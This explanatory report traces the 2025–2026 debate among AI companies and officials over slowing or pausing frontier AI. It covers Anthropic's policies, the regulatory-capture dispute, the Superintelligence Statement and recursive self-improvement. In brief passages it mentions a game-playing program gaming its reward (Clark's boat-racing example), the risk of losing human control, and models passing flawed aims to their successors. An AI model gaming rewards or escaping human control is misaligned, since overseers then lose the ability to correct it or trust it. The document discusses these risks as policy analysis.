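His main example was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, the first of the conditional promises to pause. He said Anthropic learned in the following months that people inside other companies had been trying to introduce similar policies, and could now tell their bosses that Anthropic already had one. He said much the same had happened with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, where Anthropic published its results even though they sometimes had commercial value.

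The policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's, so the theory has some support. But Amodei himself said employees there were already pushing for them, and writing a policy document requires little sacrifice from a company. Stronger evidence would be rivals copying a larger sacrifice, such as holding back a finished model for months, but Amodei gave Kantrowitz no example of that.

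The industry can also influence Anthropic. Amodei said it helps to be a powerful commercial competitor, but staying powerful takes a great deal of money. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic was in talks to raise up to $5 billion more, and the possible investors included Gulf states whose money it had once seemed keen to avoid. In an internal message obtained by *Wired*, Amodei told staff that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. OpenAI's spokesperson told Kantrowitz that the company's decisions on partnerships, releases and funding had become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic".

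### "So that we don't have to slow down"

At Anthropic's first developer conference, in May, Amodei said that new models would come more often and that "the pace is increasing". Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, told Kantrowitz that most of its engineers used AI in their work and that this was speeding the company up "quite a bit". Kantrowitz concluded that Amodei, contrary to what his critics believed, planned to accelerate.

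Amodei told him that he got very angry when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down. His father, Riccardo, had died in 2006 after a long illness. Within three or four years, better treatment raised its cure rate from 50% to roughly 95%, and Amodei saw his father's death as proof of how much a few years can matter. After his father died, Amodei, a graduate student at Princeton, switched from physics to biology. He later moved to AI because he thought biology had become too complex for human researchers to understand by themselves.

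This is a serious argument against slowing AI, because people will die of diseases that faster progress might have cured. It applies equally to Amodei's later proposal. Its strength depends on what is slowed, since doctors and biologists could keep using existing models while AI companies took longer to develop new ones.

In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still hoped to avoid a slowdown. He said his warnings about the risks might persuade people to invest in safety research while progress continued, "so that we don't have to slow down". He also did not think one company could achieve much by slowing down alone, since its rivals and China would carry on. Some people claimed to know that AI could never be built safely, and he called their arguments "gobbledygook". He was just as scornful of very rich companies that wanted no regulation for ten years and accused anyone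 worried about safety of wanting control.

In the summer of 2025, Huang and Amodei disagreed about how loudly to warn the public, how much of a model to make open, and which rules and export controls the government should impose. Both wanted more capable AI soon, so they were not yet arguing about whether to slow down. At the time, Amodei angrily rejected the position on pacing that he later took.

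Amodei told Kantrowitz that he would want the industry to "slow down a lot" if models advanced by a few years while alignment techniques stayed the same. If models became much more powerful and the techniques had not improved, he would say that everyone, including China, should stop building them, though he doubted that China would listen. He was already worried that the ability to handle the risks was not keeping up with the technology, but for the time being his response was to speak up more forcefully.

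When he called for slower capability gains in September 2026, only fourteen months had passed and alignment research had made some progress, so his condition had not literally come true. But he had worried in 2025 about the gap between capability and alignment, and by 2026 he thought capability was growing drastically faster than alignment.

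## Autumn 2025: the charge of regulatory capture and the first talk of slowing

In October 2025 a White House adviser repeated Nvidia's charge that Anthropic was lobbying for regulatory capture. This time the dispute involved a specific law, California's newly passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans. Anthropic was the only major developer to have backed it. Over the next few weeks campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence, and OpenAI wrote that the whole field might one day have to decide whether to slow down.

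### Clark's essay and Sacks's answer

The exchange began with a talk by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who ran its policy work. He published the text on October 13 as "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025). Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. He thought people who looked closely at AI would instead find "a real and mysterious creature", and that some people were spending a great deal of money to persuade them there was no creature.

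Clark was optimistic about the technology because he saw no technical obstacle to much more capable systems. He was also "deeply afraid" because developers could not get those systems to do quite what they wanted. He gave an example from 2016, when he and Amodei were at OpenAI training a program to play a boat-racing game. The program scored more points by circling back to hit the same barrel, crashing into walls and catching fire on the way, than it would have by finishing the race. Clark saw the same problem in a language model that learns to pursue a rough measure of helpfulness.

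He also saw an early form of recursive self-improvement, which became central to the dispute in 2026. AI had made programmers slightly faster a couple of years before, and it was now writing parts of the tools and training systems for its successors.

Clark wanted the public to force companies to release information, including economic data for people worried about jobs and details of misaligned behavior for people worried about control. He did not propose slowing AI development. He also said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and that the industry should have policy ideas ready for one. A suspicious reader could take this as a strategy for using a crisis to advance the industry's preferred policies.

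David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported on October 14 in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

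The quarrel partly carried over from the summer. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that the White House had supported the failed proposal for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and that Anthropic had opposed the ban and then endorsed the California bill.

### Amodei's reply and the people who took sides

Amodei answered on October 21 with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), much of which lists ways Anthropic had helped the administration. The company had a $200 million agreement with the Department of War and was offering Claude across the federal government for $1. It had praised President Trump's AI plan and disagreed with a "single proposed amendment", the ban on state laws. Amodei also strongly agreed with recent remarks by Vice President Vance about getting the most good and the least harm out of AI.

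He answered the charge of regulatory capture more briefly, writing that Anthropic had supported an exemption in SB 53 for companies with annual revenue below $500 million and had proposed an early version of it. He said it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm startups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He responded to the argument that state rules could hand China the lead by saying that selling American chips to China was the greater danger. He wanted the United States to keep its lead, and he did not call for slower AI development in the statement.

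The investor Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He disclosed that his venture firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. He also counted Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the good guys, and said that some other laboratories were disregarding safety. He did not include Musk's xAI, and Musk endorsed Sacks's answer to Hoffman in one word. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" that used its influence in California to make law for the whole country. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic, and noted that the White House had just approved the Claude app for government use.

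*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in the week of Sacks's post, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, questioned the motives of some groups that campaign for AI safety. According to Zeff, the groups took Kwon's and Sacks's remarks together as an attempt to intimidate critics.

Anthropic also had critics who wanted less AI. The safety commentator Liron Shapira accepted that its employees were worried about alignment, but said that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Albergotti (2025) quoted Shapira in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, but judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

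### What the capture argument predicts

Sacks's post left most of the argument unstated. He was still making it in August 2026, when Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) described it more fully. It has four steps:

1. A leading developer warns that AI could do terrible harm.
2. Alarmed officials impose strict rules on everyone who builds it.
3. The developer complies easily, because it is rich or already does what the rules require.
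4. Startups and makers of open-weight models cannot comply, and the developer is rid of their competition.

In 2026 Sacks allowed that Anthropic might have acted from ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors. "Regardless", he said, it was a form of regulatory capture because it "creates moats" that new companies could not cross, according to MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot* (2026). He had moved from a claim about Anthropic's motives to a claim about the effect of the rules, which is easier to test. Albergotti's view that the founders are sincere does not answer the second claim.

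If the charge of regulatory capture is right, Anthropic should favor rules with high fixed costs, such as licenses or government approval before release, because fixed costs burden small companies most. It should want those rules to cover small companies and make it hard to publish model weights. It should back strict bills more eagerly than mild ones. Other large developers should support the same rules, which would also protect them from smaller competitors.

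### What Anthropic lobbied for

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, before deploying a powerful new model, a report on those risks. They must also protect whistleblowers and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers that break their published commitments face fines.

Some of Anthropic's reasons for supporting the bill fit the charge. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on September 8, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, so the law would require little change from it. It also hoped for "a level playing field", because without a legal duty companies might cut back on safety work and disclosure to compete. A careful company has a commercial interest in stopping its rivals from doing that. But the rivals Anthropic named here were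 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, none of which was a struggling startup.

Anthropic also wanted the law to go further. It worried that the bill's threshold might miss some powerful models, and it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules. Each of these changes could raise the cost of complying, and regulators' updates could do so without a new vote. Someone who fears regulatory capture therefore has more reason to watch these requests than the bill itself.

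The exemption for smaller companies is the clearest evidence against the charge. Anthropic supported a limit of $500 million in annual revenue, and by October 2025 its own revenue was running at $7 billion a year, fourteen times that limit. A successful startup might outgrow the exemption quickly (Anthropic's revenue had grown sevenfold in nine months), but by then it would have $500 million a year in revenue to pay for a safety report.

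The bill also applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A training run of that size would keep roughly 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for a year and cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Any company that can spend that much can also afford the paperwork, so computing costs keep startups out of frontier training far more effectively than SB 53 does.

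The duties Anthropic described would not stop a company from publishing a model's weights either. After the legislature passed the bill, Meta, which has given models away, called it a step in the right direction with room for improvement, according to *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a critical survey of the industry's lobbying based on the website AI Lab Watch.

Anthropic was also less keen on stricter bills. In 2024 it declined to support the original version of California's SB 1047, which it said went too far toward prescribing technical measures. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic told the governor that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. Musk endorsed SB 1047, and so backed a stricter law than Anthropic was willing to support. In 2025 Clark also criticized New York's RAISE Act, another safety bill. The survey, whose author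 thought even SB 53 and the RAISE Act too weak, concludes that Anthropic "basically opposes regulation that goes beyond transparency".

Anthropic supported rules about as strict as the standards it already met, and resisted or doubted stricter ones. This record suggests self-interest, but of a different kind from regulatory capture. A company trying to use regulation to keep out competitors would have wanted the stricter bills.

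The other large developers did not act as one would expect if the regulatory capture argument were right. OpenAI opposed SB 53, and OpenAI, Meta and Google all supported overriding state AI laws. They may have preferred no rules to rules that protected both them and Anthropic from competitors, but then that protection cannot have been worth much to them. Companies can also serve their own interests by preventing rules. Technology executives and investors were putting more than $100 million into a political fund that favored AI development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*, which lists OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Chris Lehane among those involved.

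Amodei said Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing customers under Chinese control. Axios thought the company's lobbying might help it recruit researchers who cared about safety, but would not help it in Trump's Washington. The charge of regulatory capture fits the export controls Anthropic wanted better than it fits SB 53, because the controls would hold back foreign competitors without affecting Anthropic's own supply of chips.

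Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the states' activity was weak. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 to follow the approach of a group of academics and industry experts that Governor Gavin Newsom had assembled. Anthropic's support may have helped the bill pass, but that does not explain why so many other states were writing AI laws.

The charge is therefore mostly wrong about SB 53. It is stronger against a limit on how fast capability may grow, because such a limit could keep trailing companies from catching up with the leaders. Opponents of pacing made that argument in 2026.

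### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, the day after Amodei's reply, the Future of Life Institute published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably". The institute used "superintelligence" to mean systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

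Unlike the six-month pause in the institute's 2023 letter, the prohibition in the new statement has no end date, but companies could keep improving models short of superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed both, said the new proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, printed his comment a few paragraphs below the call for a prohibition. Russell has a point, because developers could lift the ban by meeting its conditions, but it would still be a ban until they did.

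The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or decide that scientists had reached a consensus. The prohibition is also hard to apply in advance, because developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training. A company might build a prohibited system before anyone knew. Regulators would need a cruder measure, such as a limit on training compute or on AI-run research, and the statement does not specify one.

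More than 700 people had signed the statement when it appeared, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* soon reported over 50,000 signers, and by June 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015. The first signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The company founders Steve Wozniak of Apple and Richard Branson of Virgin also signed, but neither was building frontier AI.

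The institute also published a poll of American adults. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation of advanced AI, and only 5% supported the existing unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. His conclusion goes beyond the answers, since a person can want regulation and still want the United States to develop superintelligence first. The 64% who opposed developing it before it was provably safe and controllable are better evidence for his case.

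Very few people at the leading developers signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted them that November:

| Developer | Signers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 current staff, no leaders |
| Google DeepMind | 5 current staff, no leaders |
| OpenAI | 4 current staff, no leaders |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None |
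| Z.ai | Peng Zhang, chief executive |

Leo Gao was one of the OpenAI signers, according to Particle.news' *Hundreds Sign Cross-Spectrum Call to Prohibit Superintelligent AI Development*. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk did not sign, though Musk had signed the 2023 letter. Zhang, whose Chinese company makes the GLM models, was the only head of an AI developer who signed.

### Huang, OpenAI and Microsoft in November

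On November 5 Huang told the *Financial Times* at a conference in London that "China is going to win the AI race". He said "cynicism" was holding back the West, including the United States and Britain, and that "we need more optimism". He complained that American states might produce "50 new regulations", while Chinese energy subsidies made it cheap for companies there to run Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Slashdot's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says China 'Will Win' AI Race With US* (2025) quotes him as saying "Power is free." *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he also blamed export restrictions.

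Nvidia released a softer statement from Huang late the same day. In it, he said that China was "nanoseconds behind America" (TRT World, *Nvidia CEO says China will 'win the AI race'*, 2025) and that it was vital that America win "by racing ahead and winning developers worldwide" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says China is Going to Win AI Race*). Neither version left much room for slowing down. Amodei had argued in February that a country with a two-year lead could spend six months on safety, which a lead of nanoseconds would not allow. But Huang also opposed the export controls that Amodei hoped would create the longer lead. His complaints about electricity and state laws were separate from each other, because no AI rule in California affects what a Chinese data center pays for power.

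The next day OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which treated slowing as a real possibility. OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. It described the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic and said safety research could inform global decisions, such as "whether the whole field should slow development" to study these systems more carefully as they approached recursive self-improvement.

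OpenAI left the question of a slowdown for later. It named no capability that would trigger one, and did not say how long it should last or who would decide. Its firmest rule was that nobody should *deploy* a superintelligent system without being able to align and control it, which would still allow a company to build one without releasing it. By contrast, OpenAI said that AI at about the level of late 2025 "should diffuse everywhere", that most developers should face minimal new regulation, and that there should be no "50-state patchwork" of rules. It did ask frontier laboratories to share safety research and find ways to reduce the pressure to race one another, and a joint slowdown would need that kind of cooperation.

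In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an AI system that could do research on its own by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. OpenAI said the field might need to slow down near that goal, but it had no date for deciding whether to do so.

Microsoft published Mustafa Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) on the same day, November 6. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that a new agreement with OpenAI had freed Microsoft to pursue superintelligence by itself. Suleyman was to lead the work. In his essay, he asked how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, and wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer. He added that people would have to keep it contained forever,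 and that every laboratory and government would have to take part.

He proposed building a different kind of system, "humanist superintelligence", which would have limited autonomy and would mostly work in particular fields, such as medicine or energy, where he thought it would be easier to control. He gave as an early example a Microsoft diagnostic system that solved up to 85% of a set of very hard published medical cases, compared with about 20% for human doctors. He argued that developers should first avoid harm and then accelerate.

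Suleyman's proposal would limit what a system may do more than how fast its abilities grow. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that to "accelerate at all costs" would be "a crazy suicide mission", but he also called himself an accelerationist who wanted to go as fast as possible. He was willing to give up some capability to keep people in control. Albergotti noted that this suited Microsoft's business, because companies buying office software want reliability more than brilliance. It is unclear how long a system would stay narrow if its makers had to compete with general systems. Suleyman acknowledged this difficulty, writing that less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster, and he called it a "collective action problem" that companies and governments would have to solve together.

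Suleyman did not propose a joint slowdown as the solution. He ended his essay by recruiting staff and announcing that a new cluster of Nvidia chips was running. He later said that Microsoft would hold back superintelligence until it could prove control, according to Particle.news' *Mustafa Suleyman Sets 'Humanist Superintelligence' Red Lines*, but that promise covered only Microsoft.

No head of a frontier developer is known to have called for a general slowdown in 2025. Amodei said in July that he would want one if capabilities advanced rapidly without progress on alignment, but he did not think that had happened. Peng Zhang came closest by signing the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, but Z.ai was not among the leading developers, and the prohibition would have let it keep improving its models until they reached superintelligence.

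## January to June 2026: Anthropic asks for a way to pause

In January 2026 the heads of two leading developers, Hassabis and Amodei, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that they would like AI to advance more slowly. They were sharing a stage to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at essentially all mental work. Amodei thought AI might surpass humans at everything within one or two years. Hassabis put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50%.

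According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said "a slightly slower pace" than even he expected might be good, so that society could get the change right, but it "would require some coordination". Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own and wished he had five to ten years. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, said, "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei replied that he could not, because America's adversaries were building the same technology and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them, and he still proposed denying them chips.

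Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported that Hassabis went further on another panel. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, he said, "I think so." The article also attributes to Amodei the remark that a slower pace "would be better for the world", but the Forum's transcript attributes it to Hassabis.

Transformer described the executives as being in a prisoner's dilemma: each would like everyone to slow down, but none will do so alone. Only governments could resolve it, but at the same meeting Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned that the institutions through which governments cooperate were under threat.

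The two men also differed on how much time was left before AGI. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Hassabis considered current systems "nowhere near" AGI and thought reaching it might take one or two more breakthroughs. Yann LeCun, who had left Meta to start his own company, said in Davos that language models would never reach it. Anyone who agrees with LeCun has little reason to slow the development of those models for fear of superintelligence.

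### "Fundamentally untenable"

On January 26 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI. In it he called the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast. An agreement or a law might stop every company in the democracies, but authoritarian countries would keep going. He did not see how anyone could persuade them to stop, because the technology has so much economic and military value and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a deal. Democracies that stopped might then be at the mercy of a stronger autocracy.

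Amodei did allow for "a slight moderation". As he had proposed in 2025, this would use some of the lead that chip controls would give the democracies. He also thought there was a decent chance that much stronger measures would become necessary, but he wanted stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger first.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supported the export controls but complained that Amodei had committed himself to racing and ruled out most of what might help. He also thought treating China so openly as an adversary made a good outcome less likely. Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that Amodei had reversed the burden of proof. Stewart thought a company should have to show that its project will not destroy the world, rather than leaving critics to prove that it will.

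Amodei is also inconsistent about what counts as evidence. He says people who predict that AI will inevitably seek power mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. But his claim that authoritarian governments would never agree to stop is itself an argument about incentives, and he cites no failed negotiation to support it.

Amodei's own plan further weakens the claim. He expects export controls to work because the recipe, though it may be simple, takes an enormous number of chips. If the controls could delay China by several years, the democracies could slow down more than slightly, and they would have something to offer China in return for a deal. Amodei could answer that Washington had largely rejected the controls he wanted, so the democracies had no such lead to use or bargain with.

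Other doubts concerned Amodei himself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called Amodei's essay partly "a novella-length marketing message", since Anthropic sells itself on safety, though he did not think Amodei insincere. Kahn also noted that Amodei had predicted in early 2025 that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. That was largely true at Anthropic, but at most other businesses the share was 20% to 40%.

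### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Four weeks after the essay, Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out "AI Safety Levels", each a package of safeguards for models of a given capability. In the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

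The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on February 24. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. But it turned security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights into a recommendation for the industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. In place of the promise to pause, the company promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments".

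Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- **Unclear thresholds.** The company could not always tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high.
- **The political climate.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models reached dangerous levels, and the US government was more interested in competitiveness and growth.
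- **Cost.** Some of the safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company to put in place. RAND had judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

All three rested on an argument about rivals. If one developer paused and the rest did not, the policy says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME*, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the promise before it had been forced to choose between pausing and falling behind.

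The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The first version limited this exception to an "extreme emergency", but the second version broadened it. They add that the promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger a very expensive pause.

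Williams and Freund concluded that, on balance, dropping a promise was better than keeping one the company would not honor, but they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a real pause would have shown the world that a leading company considered the danger serious, and that a report admitting high risk would not have the same effect if the company carried on. Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies, and some might now feel free to weaken theirs. Their most pointed criticism was that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should lobby harder for regulation.

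The February policy also set a much higher threshold for AI that does AI research. Previously, Anthropic had to write a full safety case once a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model now reaches the threshold when it could compress two years of AI progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

### How AI could build its successor

The idea behind that threshold, recursive self-improvement, goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and quickly surpass human intelligence, as *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts. In its present form it would happen gradually:

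1. A company trains a model that is good at writing code and running experiments.
2. Its staff use the model to build the next one faster than they could by themselves.
3. The next model is better at the same work, so it speeds up the one after that by more.
4. Staff hand over more of the work, until a model can design and train its successor without them.

By early 2026 the leading developers were in the third step, and it is uncertain whether they will reach the fourth. Hassabis said at Davos that nobody yet knew if the loop could run without a human, especially in fields where checking an answer takes a physical experiment. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more confident. In May he put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, Axios reported.

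The loop can also run into bottlenecks. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a job that do not speed up limit how much faster the whole job can go. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work of building a model ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. The job then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10, or 0.28, of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80% took no time at all, the job would go only five times faster. AI does little to shorten chipmaking or training runs.

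The prospect of recursive self-improvement changed the debate about slowing down. Longer testing before release does not interrupt the loop, because it runs on models that a company uses internally. A small lead could grow by itself, so a company would lose more by pausing alone. And if a model has a subtle flaw in its aims, it might pass the flaw on to successors that people understand less and less well. In December 2025, OpenAI had also described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

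### The evidence of June 4

On June 4 the Anthropic Institute, the company's research group on the effects of AI, published *When AI builds itself*, an account by Marina Favaro and Clark of how far the process had gone inside Anthropic. The press widely repeated three of its figures. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without AI.

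The first figure shows who wrote the code, but not who decided what it should do. The second measures quantity, and Anthropic says it is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. (The article gives the baseline once as 2024 and once as 2021 to 2025.) Still, output per engineer had been flat for four years before it began to climb in 2025, so something at Anthropic did change. The third figure is a set of guesses. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and notes that METR, a research group that tests AI systems, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

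Because of the bottlenecks, even a true fourfold gain for each researcher would not make Claude improve four times as fast. Anthropic had already reached one bottleneck, because its staff could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. Direct evidence of faster progress would have to come from measuring the models. METR estimated that the length of software tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. That fits the idea that AI is speeding up AI research, but larger training runs could also explain it.

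Anthropic also tested Claude on research itself:

| Task | Result | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up the code that trains a small model | Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025; Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026 | Anthropic set the goal in advance, and the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is |
| Find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one | Claude agents closed 97% of the performance gap; two researchers closed 23% in about a week | People chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models |
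| Choose the next step in a research session | Mythos Preview beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time | Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone astray; where the researcher had chosen well, models won only about 20% of the time |

Claude was therefore very good at reaching a goal that somebody else had set, but much less reliable at choosing one, as Anthropic acknowledged. Anthropic thought that skill at reaching set goals may be enough to keep progress accelerating, because most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It thought the most likely outcome was that AI would do most of the work while people chose the direction and judged the results. It thought progress was unlikely to stall, and was least certain what would happen to alignment if models began to build their successors alone.

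### A brake pedal for the industry

The article made news for its last part, in which Favaro and Clark argued that humanity would benefit from being able to "slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that society and alignment research could keep up. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Clark told the BBC's *Newsnight* that day that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

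Anthropic asked for the means to pause but did not say it was time to use them. Many headlines made the request sound like a demand to stop at once, and Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause". Scientific American was more accurate, writing that companies "should be ready to slow down".

Anthropic compared arranging a pause to nuclear arms control. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic cited as a precedent the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. But it warned that such systems had taken decades to build, that training runs are far easier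 to hide than missile silos, and that the chips used for training have many other uses.

A data center large enough for frontier training is hard to hide, but it is difficult to tell what the chips inside are doing, because the same machines can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Inspectors could count chips from outside, but they would need access to the company's systems to confirm that it had stopped training.

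Verification may not be enough either. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by carrying on even when it knows everyone else has stopped, so an agreement also needs penalties. Anthropic described its own situation as less severe than that, because it expected to stop once it was sure the others would too. If every developer felt the same way, trustworthy inspections would solve most of the problem. But Anthropic also wrote that whoever continued during a pause "could inherit the lead", and it proposed no penalty for cheating.

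The article went further than Amodei had in January. He had dismissed a stop partly because nobody could enforce it, and Anthropic now proposed to help build a means of enforcement. The article still followed the reasoning of the February policy. Favaro and Clark wrote that a pause by one laboratory was "achievable immediately" but would mainly change which laboratory was ahead.

Skeptics in the industry and the White House said that Anthropic exaggerated the worst cases and was using safety as a pretext to slow its rivals, TechCentral.ie reported. The charge about rivals fits this proposal poorly, because Anthropic would have to stop too, but a pause could still help a company near the front keep its position. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, and an account of how much Claude had sped up its engineers was good advertising. Ethan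 Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in it.

Trump said he had discussed possible cooperation on AI safety during a recent visit to Beijing, although American officials and technology executives had long argued that any slowdown would give China the advantage. The same week, he signed an order giving the government 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful models before release.

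### From publishing tests to blocking releases

Later in June, Amodei asked for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He explained that Anthropic had previously backed transparency laws because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. Mythos Preview's ability to find security flaws had changed his mind, and he now wanted the United States to regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft.

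Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a certain level of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to protect their models' weights from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

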